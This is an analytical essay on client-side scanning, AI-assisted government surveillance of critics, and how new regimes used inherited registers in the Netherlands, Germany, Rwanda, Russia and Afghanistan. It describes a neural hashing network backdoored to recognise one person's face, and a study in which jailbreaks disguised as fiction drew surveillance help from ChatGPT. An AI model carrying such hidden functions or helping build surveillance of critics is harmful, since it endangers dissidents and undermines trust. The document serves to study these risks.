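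### What it takes to add a new target

NeuralHash only tests whether two pictures are the same, so it will match a protest poster as readily as an abuse image if the poster's hash is on the list. Apple's reassurance to users that the program "knows nothing at all about CSAM images" (child sexual abuse material) meant only that nobody had trained it on such pictures.

*Bugs in our Pockets*, by Abelson and colleagues, treats every scanner as a black box that takes in an unencrypted picture and outputs a verdict. The box works the same way whatever its target, so a government could look for dissidents just by adding pictures of, say, a religious leader to the list of images the scanner checks for, or by having the classifier retrained. A software update could extend scanning from pictures to text or sound. Outsiders would struggle to notice such changes, because the law forbids publishing the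 abuse images behind the list. The paper concludes that only policy would keep the scanner to its original purpose.

A government could make the change openly, by passing a law, or secretly, by coercing or hacking the curator. A subtler method is to alter a real abuse image until its hash matches that of a political photo, and then submit the altered image. An auditor who looked through the pictures behind the list would find only abuse images, but phones would flag the political photo.

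Jain and colleagues showed that the hashing program itself can hide a second purpose. They took the design of a neural network that had won a Facebook competition for spotting copied images and trained it both to do that job and to recognise one particular person's face. Adding a single illegal-looking picture to the list switched on the face recognition. The network then identified the target in new photos 67 per cent of the time, and was still as good at finding copies. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to expose the second function, because the network did not flag faces in general or recognise other people.

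The experiment assumes an attacker who supplies the hashing program, sets its threshold and sees the flagged pictures. A state agency might have that much control if the law required companies to use official software. Missing a third of the photos would matter little to such an agency, since it might need only one match to learn whose phone held pictures of the target.

The one well-known client-side scanner with a political target is Green Dam, which China required in 2009 on every new PC sold in the country. The authorities presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement, and reported them. Green Dam shows that a government can hide political targets behind a popular purpose. It is weaker evidence about how a tool built in good faith changes, because the state that ordered it already censored its critics.

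### The reply from two British officials

Levy and Robinson accept that "mission creep" is a legitimate concern, but consider it relatively simple to fix. The world's child-protection charities would agree on one list, cryptography would show that every copy was identical, and independent auditors would check that the list contained only abuse images. Levy and Robinson also point out that in the US, a company moderator usually reviews a match first, then NCMEC, and only then the police, so the moderators would still be a safeguard if NCMEC were corrupt.

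They add that phones already run software with far more power than a scanner would need. Operating-system makers and antivirus companies could search people's files today, and users trust them not to. They call the fear that governments would write the scanning code "facile", because no competent government would want to do so. If they are right, the attacker in the face-recognition experiment would have no opportunity to carry out the attack. Jain and colleagues disagree, pointing to proposed laws that would let public bodies supply the detection tools.

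The two sides are partly worried about different things. A fixed, audited list is a good defence against secret additions, though an auditor would also have to test the hashing program to catch the tricks described above. It would not stop a parliament from openly voting to add a second category, because that would be within the rules. This safeguard also suits hash lists better than classifiers, because an auditor can check a list entry by entry, but a neural network has no separate entry for each thing it flags.

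Levy and Robinson have stronger evidence about the benefits. In 2021 NCMEC sent 102,842 reports to Britain's National Crime Agency, which passed 20,038 to local police. That year, police arrested or interviewed over 6,500 people for offences related to child abuse and safeguarded over 8,700 children. The two officials acknowledge that they cannot say how many of those outcomes resulted from the reports.

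### How many flags are false

Suppose, for illustration, that a scanner checks 10 billion messages, one in a million of which is illegal. It detects 90 per cent of the illegal messages and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the legal ones.

- There are 10,000 illegal messages, and the scanner flags 9,000 of them.
- There are about 9,999,990,000 legal messages, and the scanner flags about 10 million of them.

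Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct, even though the scanner correctly classifies about 99.9 per cent of legal messages. In general, if *b* is the share of messages that are illegal, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*a*). When *b* is tiny, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate.

At 30 seconds per false flag, one reviewer would need more than 10,000 eight-hour days to check all 10 million. Jain and colleagues report that WhatsApp, Signal, iCloud and similar encrypted services together carry more than 100 billion messages a day, so the example covers less than a tenth of one day's traffic.

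The assumption about how rare illegal content is seems realistic. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as child-abuse material, or 2.7 in a million, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). But hash matching has a false-alarm rate much lower than the assumed 0.1 per cent. The next table changes only that rate in the example. Except in the first row, the rates come from tests or assumptions about pictures, so they don't show the false-alarm rate for text.

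| False-alarm rate | Basis for the rate | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Illustrative | About 10 million | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1 million | Apple's cautious assumption | 10,000 | 47% |
| 3 in 100 million | Apple's test of NeuralHash | 300 | 97% |
| 1 in 50 billion | Private tests of Microsoft's PhotoDNA, cited by Levy and Robinson | Fewer than 1 | Almost 100% |

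The PhotoDNA figure assumes that nobody is trying to fool the program.

Companies that scan voluntarily under a temporary EU law also have to publish error rates. These are shares of the items the software flagged or the company acted on, not of all messages, so they are comparable to the last column of the table. Google found that 1.14 per cent of its hash matches were wrong in 2023 and 0.54 per cent (10 of 1,834) in 2024. Meta reported 0.32 per cent and then 0.12 per cent, but it counted only decisions it reversed on appeal, and many people with a good case may never appeal.

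Detecting new images and grooming is less accurate. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reported that 20 per cent of its automatic flags were wrong in 2023 and 13 per cent in 2024. Both rates are far lower than that of the scanner in the example. To reach 13 per cent, that scanner could wrongly flag only about one legal message in 7 million. Yubo's rates may be lower partly because grooming is more common on an app full of teenagers than in private messages generally. Yubo may also have set a high threshold for flagging and missed many cases, which would not show up in the published rate.

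Levy and Robinson use the same reasoning against a popular compromise, in which a service would leave messages encrypted and use AI to find abusers from metadata alone. They expect this to produce a great many false accusations, because offenders are very rare and take care to behave like ordinary users. The police would have no message content that could clear the innocent.

A larger share of a scanner's flags are correct when its target is common. Suppose the same scanner, with 90 per cent detection and 0.1 per cent false alarms, searched 10 billion messages for criticism of the government, and one in 100 contained it. It would flag 90 million critical messages and about 10 million others, so nine flags in ten would be correct. A classifier too inaccurate to find rare crimes could therefore be accurate enough to find widespread opinions.

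### From abuse images to terrorist content

Companies have already extended hash matching from child abuse material to terrorist content, using a separate Shared Industry Hash Database rather than adding to the child-abuse lists. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in June 2017, building on that work, according to the Press Council's *New Strategic Plan a 'roadmap' for Big Tech-governed counter terrorism Forum*. GIFCT (2026) describes the database as a way for members to share fingerprints of known terrorist and violent extremist content. Each member decides under its own rules what to do about a match.

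GIFCT then expanded the database to include attackers' manifestos, publications carrying a terrorist group's branding, and links to web pages where the organisation Tech Against Terrorism had found terrorist content (Digital Watch's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism expands its database*). GIFCT said it broadened the list because it wanted a larger and more varied membership and because extremist activity online was changing. It made the additions publicly, whereas Levy and Robinson worry about covert changes. Their example also involves terrorist images, which a regulator with wider duties might secretly add to a child-abuse list.

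Child-abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, whoever holds them, but a manifesto is a political text that a recruiter, a reporter or a historian might share. Tech Against Terrorism's *Understanding hash list sizes* acknowledges that context often determines whether such material breaks a platform's rules or the law. The organisation uses both manual and automated classification to check its own list of 213,512 hashes. But a hash contains no information about context, so a match cannot show whether a recruiter or a historian shared the file. Abelson and colleagues note a similar problem when services simply take down footage of war crimes, because investigators and human-rights lawyers lose evidence they need.

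## What does a language model add for a government looking for critics?

Hashes and word lists don't capture context, and political criticism depends heavily on it. Unlike a keyword filter, a language model can judge what a message means, combine scattered records into a profile of one person, and write up the result for an official who has never seen the originals.

### Meaning and irony

The message "Funny how far a civil servant's salary goes when you need a villa by the lake" accuses an official of corruption without using any word a censor would think to list. A program that searches for "bribe" or "corruption" would miss it, but would flag a newspaper report praising the government's anti-corruption campaign. A language model told to flag accusations against officials could get both right, because it uses the whole sentence and the conversation around it. It can also distinguish grumbling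 from a call to protest, which is useful to a government that tolerates only grumbling.

Somebody in China has tried using a language model to pick out sensitive content, including political satire and complaints about pollution or labour disputes, for "public opinion work". In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on the system's data set, about 133,000 texts that a security researcher had found on an unsecured server. One text was a story about losing power, built on the old saying that when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter. An ordinary list of banned words would probably miss it. The data set did not identify its creators or show how accurately the system worked.

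A model's ability to detect irony depends partly on its factual knowledge, since a joke about a provincial official works only for a reader who has heard of him. The cheapest models have the least of this knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Muse Ember correctly answered 21 per cent of the questions in a knowledge test, compared with 51 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A government could make up some of the difference by adding a briefing on local names and scandals to the model's instructions.

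### The price of reading everything

Suppose a government has access to one billion messages a day, each about 50 tokens long. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Muse Ember, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna all cost $0.10 per million tokens of input, so any of them could process the day's 50 billion tokens for $5,000.

At ten seconds per message, a person would need about 350,000 eight-hour shifts to read a billion messages. Human readers would have to work for less than one and a half cents a shift to match the model's price.

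The true cost would be higher, because the model also has to write output, which costs $0.50 per million tokens. A five-token verdict on every message would add $2,500 a day. Having the model first reason about each message for 200 tokens would add $100,000 a day, or about $36 million a year. These prices are only a rough guide, because a government would probably run a model on its own computers instead of sending its citizens' messages to Meta. But a small country could afford even the most expensive version.

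Such work used to require many people. By 1988 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had more than 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to the BStU, the agency that used to look after its files. The Stasi Records Archive's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS* puts the number of informers at one for about every 90 citizens. If all 280,000 employees and informers had done nothing but read, they would have read about four-fifths of the billion messages.

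Stasi officers in postal uniforms filtered all the country's letters at 15 sorting offices, and from the 1970s the Stasi increasingly used machines to open and reseal envelopes, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents. *Schaubild Postkontrolle*, a diagram of the process from the Museum für Kommunikation Frankfurt, shows that staff pulled out letters from people under surveillance, opened them and evaluated the contents. The machines saved time on envelopes, but somebody still had to read the letters, so the Stasi had to choose whose to open.

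The $5,000 covers only the reading. Getting a billion messages in readable form is much harder, especially if they are end-to-end encrypted. A model also does not replace everything the informers did, since they joined opposition groups and reported what people said aloud to colleagues, friends and classmates. Software can do this only to the extent that people now type such things.

### Joining scattered records

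Agencies already hold or can buy many facts about people, most of them uninteresting on their own. In a March 2026 court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, two US non-profits, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), described the danger of combining these facts. They filed the brief with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

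Federal privacy law restricts what agencies can demand from a phone company without a court order, but it does not stop them from buying phone-location data from brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, bought location data from American smartphones for two and a half years, and its staff needed only internal approval to search it. US Special Operations Command bought Locate X, a product whose users can draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it, and trace where else one of them has been. Several military agencies have also bought records that can reveal which websites a person visits.

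Location records often come without names, but a few points are usually enough to identify someone, because few people share both a home and a workplace. Software can then combine those records with the person's browsing, social media posts and official files. Suppose one record places a phone at a union meeting, another shows a visit to a newspaper's page for anonymous tips, and a third is an angry post about a government department. Each is harmless on its own, but together they suggest who has been talking to the press. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, making the same point about "scattered, individually innocuous data".

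The ACLU and CDT write that AI can make surveillance "orders of magnitude more comprehensive", but they offer no measurements. Ordinary database software can already match a phone to a home address. A language model mainly adds the ability to combine text, such as posts, emails and case notes, with tables of coordinates, which older software could not easily do. It can also guess at things nobody wrote down. Bang and Gallagher report in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* that Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University said research had shown such models can infer people's personality traits and likely politics. A wrong guess could end up in a profile alongside the facts.

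Buying data has legitimate uses, including finding terrorists and foreign spies. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the department already has enough AI policy to avoid a regulatory vacuum. But a department can rewrite its own policies, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's policy left approval to the agency's own officials.

Most of the purchases that the ACLU and CDT describe are of data about people's movements and browsing, not the content of private speech. But the browser extensions that harvested chatbot conversations show that content can reach the same market.

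### What users linked to the Chinese authorities asked for

The best public evidence of officials using language models against critics comes from OpenAI's reports on some of the accounts it bans. *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes several users who appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One asked ChatGPT for promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe". The tool would supposedly scan X, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, on behalf of a government client.

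Another user wanted a proposal for a system to track travel by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from north-western China. It would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when "high-risk" people travelled. The proposal did not define "high-risk". Two more users asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which answered neither question.

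OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives more detail about one user, whom the company linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user mainly had ChatGPT polish regular status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics in China and abroad. According to one status report, 300 people in the user's province were working on such operations. The reports also described teams using AI for monitoring and profiling, and experimenting with Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own computers.

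OpenAI's investigators matched some of these claims to activity online. They found, for example, an X account that posted a fake obituary of Jie Lijian, a living dissident, in the same month as the campaign the user described. They could not confirm the claims about Chinese models. The operations seem to have been less effective than their size suggests. By the user's count, one unit made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them got over 300 shares or comments.

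These cases do not show a government using a language model to read private messages. Most of the users asked for plans, sales material or help with their writing, and OpenAI could not establish whether any Chinese agency had used the probe or the travel system. The cases also do not show how common such work is, because OpenAI sees only its own service. It described the October cases as a limited snapshot that looked like individuals using ChatGPT, not agencies adopting it. OpenAI also had a message to promote, since it published those cases alongside an appeal for "democratic AI".

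The February case is better evidence that language models are useful for the paperwork involved in repression. An operation with hundreds of staff has to explain its work to its superiors, and a model can turn rough notes into a presentable report in seconds. This saves labour, but it can also make weak evidence look stronger. For example, an official who reads a fluent summary of a suspect's opinions may not learn that it is based on two sarcastic posts.

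### Asking ChatGPT to help with surveillance

Language models can also help people build surveillance tools. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts in February 2025 that had used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool meant to find human-rights demonstrations on social media. To see how readily ChatGPT gives such help, Hussain wrote 110 requests in seven categories, including planning camera networks, profiling individuals and spreading disinformation. Half were plain requests, and the rest were jailbreaks, which disguise a request to get past a model's safeguards, for instance by presenting it as fiction.

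Hussain put the 110 requests to the free public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026, without logging in, and read every answer. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 73 of them (66 per cent). It helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 disguised ones, but the two sets asked for different things, so these figures do not measure how well the disguises worked. ChatGPT helped least often with disinformation and censorship, and most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance.

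Hussain developed the requests by trial and error and chose disguises that had already worked in a pilot, so the result does not mean that ChatGPT helps with two-thirds of all surveillance requests. One person scored the answers, though two AI models given the same task agreed with her at least 84 per cent of the time. Some of the requests could also come from people with ordinary jobs, such as designing a city's traffic cameras.

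Hussain did not compare ChatGPT's answers with the results of an hour of web searching. She acknowledges that much of the information is probably scattered across other sources, and that a skilled surveillance engineer could manage without a chatbot. The help would matter more to a police force with few engineers. The cost calculation also suggests that language models add most for governments that could not previously afford large-scale surveillance.

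### What governments could already do with keywords

Governments had automated tools for monitoring speech before language models became widely available. The ACLU and CDT cite a January 2022 document describing a social media monitoring platform that the FBI and two US border and security agencies have bought access to. Its users could search for keywords within a chosen area, map a person's contacts, and estimate people's attitudes from their wording.

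A fair comparison should allow for the keyword filter. If the filter passes on one message in 100, human readers have to check 10 million of the billion messages, which would take about 3,500 shifts. That would require a big department, but the Stasi had 26 times as many full-time staff. A language model could check the same 10 million messages for about $50. A rich and determined state therefore gains less from the model than it would if the alternative were 350,000 shifts spent reading every message. The model could still help it find the critical messages that contain none of the listed words.

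People can also evade a filter by writing in code. Chinese internet users have long written "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989. A keyword filter catches this only after somebody adds it to the list, while a language model may work out the meaning from the surrounding text or from similar posts in its training data. The model can probably interpret any code that is well known enough to rally strangers. A few friends would be safer using a private code that isn't in any model's training data, but they couldn't use it to persuade anyone else.

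### Why intimidation can tolerate errors

Language models will misjudge many messages, and when a scanner looks for something rare, false alarms far outnumber correct flags, as calculated earlier. How much these errors matter depends on what the government does with the flags.

Suppose one adult in 100 criticises the government in private messages, and a model flags 90 per cent of these critics but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. For every million adults, the police would get a list of 9,000 critics and 49,500 other people. About 85 per cent of the people on the list would not have criticised the government, so an honest court could not convict someone just for being on it.

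The same list would work well for intimidation. If the police visit everyone on it, a critic has a 90 per cent chance of a visit and a person who keeps quiet has a 5 per cent chance, so anyone who wants to avoid trouble has a strong reason to keep quiet. The deterrent depends on the gap between the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *a*, which is 85 percentage points here, however rare critics are. Keeping quiet stops offering much protection only when *a* gets close to *d*.

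A court has to give the accused a chance to answer the evidence. Courts and newspapers can also bring mistakes to light. The ACLU and CDT, for example, cite at least 12 people whom US police wrongfully arrested after face-recognition software misidentified them. A secret police force can avoid this scrutiny by staying out of court. According to a German-language reader on the Stasi from the Bundesarchiv, Germany's national archive, the Stasi kept two sets of files even when it prosecuted people. It forbade its investigators to show prosecutors the internal set, which held reports from informers planted in the cells.

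From the 1970s the Stasi increasingly used covert harassment instead of prosecuting political opponents, because East Germany wanted better relations with the West and trials hurt its image. Stasi guidelines told officers to ruin people's reputations and arrange failures in their work and social lives. The user in OpenAI's February report described similar tactics in China, including false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord and hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. These tactics require no proof, and they may frighten the neighbours just as much when officials target the wrong person.

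Errors still waste staff time, because people have to act on the names. If each visit took two officers two hours, the 58,500 visits in the example would take more than 29,000 eight-hour shifts for every million adults. A government would have to pick its targets, and each mistake would take time that officers could have spent on a real critic. Automatic penalties, such as a blocked account or a refused train ticket, would largely remove that limit.

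## When have new rulers used the surveillance records they inherited?

A new government can use its predecessors' files to find particular people. Writers on privacy often cite the Dutch population register, which came under German control in May 1940.

### The Dutch register and identity card

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since 1850. In the 1930s H. W. Methorst, director of the national statistics office, and Jacob Lentz, an inspector of the registers, introduced a uniform system with a card for each person to simplify local administration and help social research. In *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands*, Methorst and Lentz (1936) called the register a collection of "paper people" who represented real ones and gave the authorities whatever information they wanted.

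The register recorded births, marriages, deaths and changes of address. *Surviving the Holocaust* (Tammes, 2017), a study of 77,000 Amsterdam Jews, reports that municipalities also commonly recorded religion.

The Germans took over the Dutch population register along with the officials who ran it. In January 1941 they ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to fill in a form or face up to five years in prison (EHRI's *Rijksinspectie van de Bevolkingsregisters*). Nearly everyone complied. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes 2006) reports that 160,820 people registered and that the Nazis classed about 140,000 of them as Jews. Amsterdam officials compared the forms with the population register and marked the cards of Jews with a "J". Lentz's inspectorate then made a separate card index of Jews and gave a copy to the German office that chose people for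 deportation. The German security police thought this was taking too long and demanded lists directly from the municipalities.

The Nazis got much of their information from forms the victims filled out themselves, and in early 1941 the victims could hardly have foreseen what it was for. Lying on the form was risky because a clerk could look up the person's religion in the older register.

The Netherlands had no compulsory identity card before the war, so the German authorities did not inherit one. They ordered one in October 1940 and had Lentz design it, according to DBNL's *Persoonsbewijs in Nederland ingevoerd*. It had a photograph, a fingerprint and a background pattern that vanished under a quartz lamp. From January 1942 everyone aged 15 or over had to carry the card, and Jews' cards bore a large "J". The police used the cards to find Jews, resistance fighters and people avoiding forced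 labour (Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*). Lentz also set up a central card registry, so the police could easily check whether a card was genuine (National Holocaust Museum's *Identity Cards and Forgeries*).

DataEthics' *Population Improvement 2.0*, a column about a biography of Lentz, describes him as an official who wanted to build a very good system and was neither an antisemite nor a convinced supporter of the occupiers. Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, looked at statisticians and registrars in several countries who assisted in abuses or proposed data systems that could have led to them. In the twentieth-century cases, professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism seemed to matter more than ideology. A new ruler may therefore inherit willing staff even if few of them share the ruler's aims.

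### Did the register raise the Dutch death rate?

A much larger share of Jews died in the Netherlands than in Belgium or France. These are the figures from Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*:

| Country | Jewish population | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | About 104,000 | 74% |
| Belgium | 66,000 | More than 25,000 | 38% |
| France | 320,000 | About 80,000 | 25% |

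Responsible Data's *Dangerous Data* suggests that the gap may show how effective the Dutch registration system was. The Dutch historian Johan Blom gave the most weight to the country's efficient bureaucracy, particularly its almost complete register and hard-to-forge cards.

Griffioen and Zeller do not list the register among the main causes. They emphasise that the German police controlled the Dutch deportations almost alone and relied on deception, such as granting tens of thousands of temporary exemptions and then cancelling them one by one. In Belgium, violent raids quickly convinced Jews that they had to hide. Dutch networks for hiding people developed only after the strikes of April and May 1943, when most Jews had already gone. In France, the collaborating Vichy government stopped making mass arrests in October 1942, mainly because the churches protested.

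To test explanations for the low Dutch survival rate, Croes and Peter Tammes matched wartime lists of Jews from 306 municipalities against a memorial book of the dead. About 12 per cent survived in Winschoten, 25 per cent in Amsterdam, 46 per cent in Utrecht and 64 per cent in Tilburg. Survival was lower where more of the local police were pro-German and higher where more Jews had converted to Christianity, perhaps because converts knew non-Jews who could help. Since every municipality registered Jews in the same way, Croes concludes that registration can't explain the low national rate, and suggests the fierce hunt for Jews in hiding as a likelier cause.

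That conclusion goes too far. A registration system that was the same in every town can't explain why death rates differed between towns, but it could have raised the rate in all of them, and so could help explain why the Dutch rate differed from Belgium's. The local figures do show that being registered did not by itself mean death.

Other countries with registers provide a better test. Methorst and Lentz noted that Belgium had kept one since 1847 and Denmark since 1924. Jews in Belgium died at about half the rate of Jews in the Netherlands, and nearly all Danish Jews escaped to Sweden in October 1943. Blom would answer that Belgium's register was less complete because Belgians were more used to evading the authorities. The occupation of Denmark was also much milder for the first three years.

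As further evidence that the register mattered, Seltzer and Anderson write that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, and that the best explanation is that refugees avoided registering. But about 14,500 German Jews did register, and Croes found that nationally they were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews. They did better in Amsterdam, possibly because some held posts on the Jewish Council, which could arrange exemptions.

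The register very probably helped the Germans by exposing false answers and giving them addresses. Historians cannot say how many of the deaths resulted from it.

### The attack on the Amsterdam registry

Members of the Dutch resistance were producing false identity cards, which officials could expose by checking them against the register. On 27 March 1943, nine of them risked their lives to destroy the files. Dressed as policemen, they overpowered the guards at the Amsterdam registry, piled papers on the floor, soaked them in fuel and set off explosives.

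The fire destroyed only 15 per cent of the records, according to Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam*. But officials could not use the archive for a long time, and in the confusion sympathetic civil servants slipped in false entries. Someone betrayed the group, and the Germans shot almost all the attackers and their helpers that July.

In April 1944 British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that housed the central card files. The raid killed 59 employees, some of whom had been secretly sabotaging the checks. According to the Anne Frank House, it also made forging cards and looking after people in hiding much easier. Most of the Jews who would die were already dead by then, so the raid probably helped mainly people still in hiding.

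After the war, too late to help the people listed, the Dutch authorities removed religion from the register and told municipalities to send in the cards marked "J" so they could be destroyed.

### Punch cards and the Holocaust

The German censuses of 1933 and 1939 used punch-card machines from Dehomag, IBM's German subsidiary. In 2001 the journalist Edwin Black argued that these machines had let the Nazis identify and locate Jews very quickly, and that IBM's managers in New York had knowingly profited.

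Historians broadly accept that Dehomag did extensive business with the Nazi state, and IBM's links with it are well documented, but many think Black exaggerated what the machines contributed to the killing. Local officials often compiled deportation lists from the membership records of Jewish communities and from police card files, which clerks could sort by hand. In Poland and the occupied Soviet Union, where most of the victims lived, the killers usually didn't need a census because they rounded up whole communities.

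Seltzer and Anderson distinguish between national totals, counts for small areas, and records of individuals. National totals are useful for propaganda and planning, but usually of limited use for carrying out an abuse. Officials can use counts for a village or city block to direct a search, and records with names and addresses to make arrests. The Nazis certainly got totals from punch cards, and the 1939 census collected information on people's grandparents. The evidence that punch-card machines produced the names for deportations is much weaker.

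The officials' motives are also hard to judge. Seltzer and Anderson criticise René Carmille, the head of France's statistical service, for proposing a large new data-gathering project during the occupation. Yet the Germans arrested Carmille in 1944 for resistance work, and he died in the Dachau concentration camp.

### German police lists of homosexual men

From 1871, Paragraph 175 of the German penal code made sex between men a crime. In 1885 the Berlin police set up a unit that kept lists and photographs of men it knew or believed to be homosexual. Historians call the lists the "pink lists". The unit enforced the law and also pursued people who blackmailed these men. During the Weimar Republic, the democracy that lasted until 1933, the Berlin police tolerated many gay bars, and men could be on a list without facing prosecution.

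The Nazis took over the police forces and their files in 1933. In October 1934 the Gestapo, the secret political police, told forces across Germany to send in the names of men they knew to be homosexual. The government greatly widened Paragraph 175 in 1935 and opened a central office for combating homosexuality and abortion in 1936. Annual convictions rose from under 1,000 in 1934 to more than 8,000 in 1938. The police arrested about 100,000 men during the Nazi period, and the regime sent between 5,000 and 15,000 to concentration camps.

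Judging by its order, the Gestapo almost certainly wanted the lists, but nobody knows what share of the arrests began with an old entry. Neighbours denounced many men, and police interrogators forced others to name their partners. The wider law also made it easier to convict. The old lists probably mattered most in the early years, when they gave detectives a first set of people to question.

Purpose limitation might not have helped these men, because the police had compiled the lists to enforce Paragraph 175 and the Nazi police used them to enforce a broader version of the same law, with far harsher treatment. West Germany kept the Nazi wording until 1969.

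### Ethnic identity cards in Rwanda

Belgium, which ruled Rwanda between the world wars, set up a population register there and issued identity cards in the 1930s. Each card gave the holder's ethnic group, usually Hutu or Tutsi. These categories had been rather fluid, according to Seltzer and Anderson, and the register helped make them rigid. The Belgians favoured the Tutsi minority at the time, on pseudoscientific racial grounds.

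The Belgians kept the system when they switched their support to the Hutu in 1959, and so did the Hutu-led governments after independence in 1962. Local offices sent monthly statistics by ethnic group to the capital, along with lists of births, deaths, marriages and people who had moved. In an August 1993 peace accord, the government and Tutsi-led rebels agreed to remove ethnicity from official documents, but the old cards were still in use in April 1994.

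In April 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda began a genocide that killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about 100 days. Militiamen and soldiers at roadblocks demanded identity cards and killed people whose cards said "Tutsi". Survivors, witnesses and court records describe this in such detail that nobody seriously disputes it.

Less is known about the register behind the cards. Seltzer and Anderson write that the organisers used it to help plan the killings, but that its role "has yet to be spelled out in detail". In the countryside many killers already knew which of their neighbours were Tutsi, so the cards were most useful to them in towns and on the roads, where people were strangers. At roadblocks they also killed people who had no card or who looked Tutsi to them. Without the cards, the genocide would probably still have happened, but more people might have been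 able to flee through the roadblocks.

### From the KGB to SORM

The Soviet security services tapped telephones to watch foreigners, officials and dissidents. In 1949 prisoners in a laboratory at Marfino, near Moscow, compared recorded voices to help identify a man who had phoned the American embassy to warn it about Soviet atomic spying. The KGB, the main security service from 1954, later had a department for telephone tapping and hidden microphones. In the 1980s its engineers worked on a more automated interception system, which became SORM, from the Russian for "system for operative investigative activities".

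After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Russia split up the KGB, and the domestic part eventually became the Federal Security Service (FSB). The 1993 constitution protected the privacy of calls and letters unless a court ordered otherwise, but the government kept building SORM, its system for intercepting communications. Rules introduced in the 1990s required phone companies, and then internet providers, to install interception equipment at their own expense and connect it to the FSB. An officer needs a court order but does not have to show it to the company, which the European Court of Human Rights later condemned. A 2016 law also made companies store the content of messages and calls for up to six months.

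In December 2011, during protests over a disputed election, a pro-Kremlin news site published recordings of private calls by the opposition politician Boris Nemtsov. Nobody has proved who made them. The FSB's legal powers and technical connections are public knowledge, but its secrecy makes it hard to link particular acts of repression to SORM.

The FSB inherited a method, trained staff and a habit of direct access, which mattered more than any old recordings. SORM shows that a country can hold elections and adopt a constitution that protects privacy, yet leave an interception system in place for a later government that wants to use it. But it is a poor example of a well-meant tool going wrong, because the KGB had built its interception system for political control.

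### Afghan databases after the Taliban takeover

Before the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the Afghan government and its foreign backers had collected fingerprints, iris scans and personal details from millions of people to issue identity cards and pay staff. One database existed specifically to stop criminals and Taliban members from joining the army and police.

Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (2022) examined six of these systems. The organisation interviewed judges, former officials, UN staff and US military officers, among others.

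| System | Who or what it covered | Evidence of Taliban access or use |
|---|---|---|
| National identity card | Citizens' ethnicity, religion, job and biometrics | Some reports of breaches, but no documented case of targeting |
| US military database | At least 2.5 million people, including suspects and Afghans working for the US | Taliban reportedly captured handheld scanners with some records stored on them |
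| Afghan police and army biometrics | Members of the forces, checked against prison and police records | Unknown |
| Army and police payroll | Staff, their addresses, relatives and character witnesses | Conflicting accounts |
| Intelligence service payroll | Staff of the former spy agency | One former official says the Taliban seized equipment, which Human Rights Watch could not verify |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges, their families, addresses and cars | Judges report searches and an arrest that they link to the data |

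The best evidence of actual use comes from a former military commander. Taliban fighters detained him for 12 days in November 2021, took his fingerprints and scanned his eyes with an American-made device. He said they threatened to kill him if it confirmed he had been in the military. The device found no match, and they released him. He had also seen Taliban at checkpoints comparing faces with lists of former soldiers and police.

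The judges' accounts are less direct. One said that Taliban members looking for her went to her mother's home, and she believed that only the Supreme Court system held that address. Others had heard from an online group that fingerprints helped the Taliban identify a judge at a passport office. Both stories are plausible, but a neighbour or a former colleague could also have supplied the information.

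Accounts conflict on whether the Taliban gained access to the Afghan army's payroll data. A former official told a journalist that they had. A former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell and thought the US had removed the servers. Thompson reports in *A cautionary tale on mass data collection, from Afghanistan* that people with direct knowledge of the digitisation projects confirmed Taliban access to databases. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* draws a more cautious conclusion from the Human Rights Watch findings. Nationality for All, a group concerned with statelessness, found no concrete evidence that the US military database had been breached.

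In August 2021, a Taliban commander boasted that his unit was using scanners to tap into national databases and find journalists and human-rights workers. He had good reason to exaggerate, since the claim would frighten people even if it was false. Human Rights Watch documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in the first eleven weeks of Taliban rule, but did not establish how the perpetrators found them.

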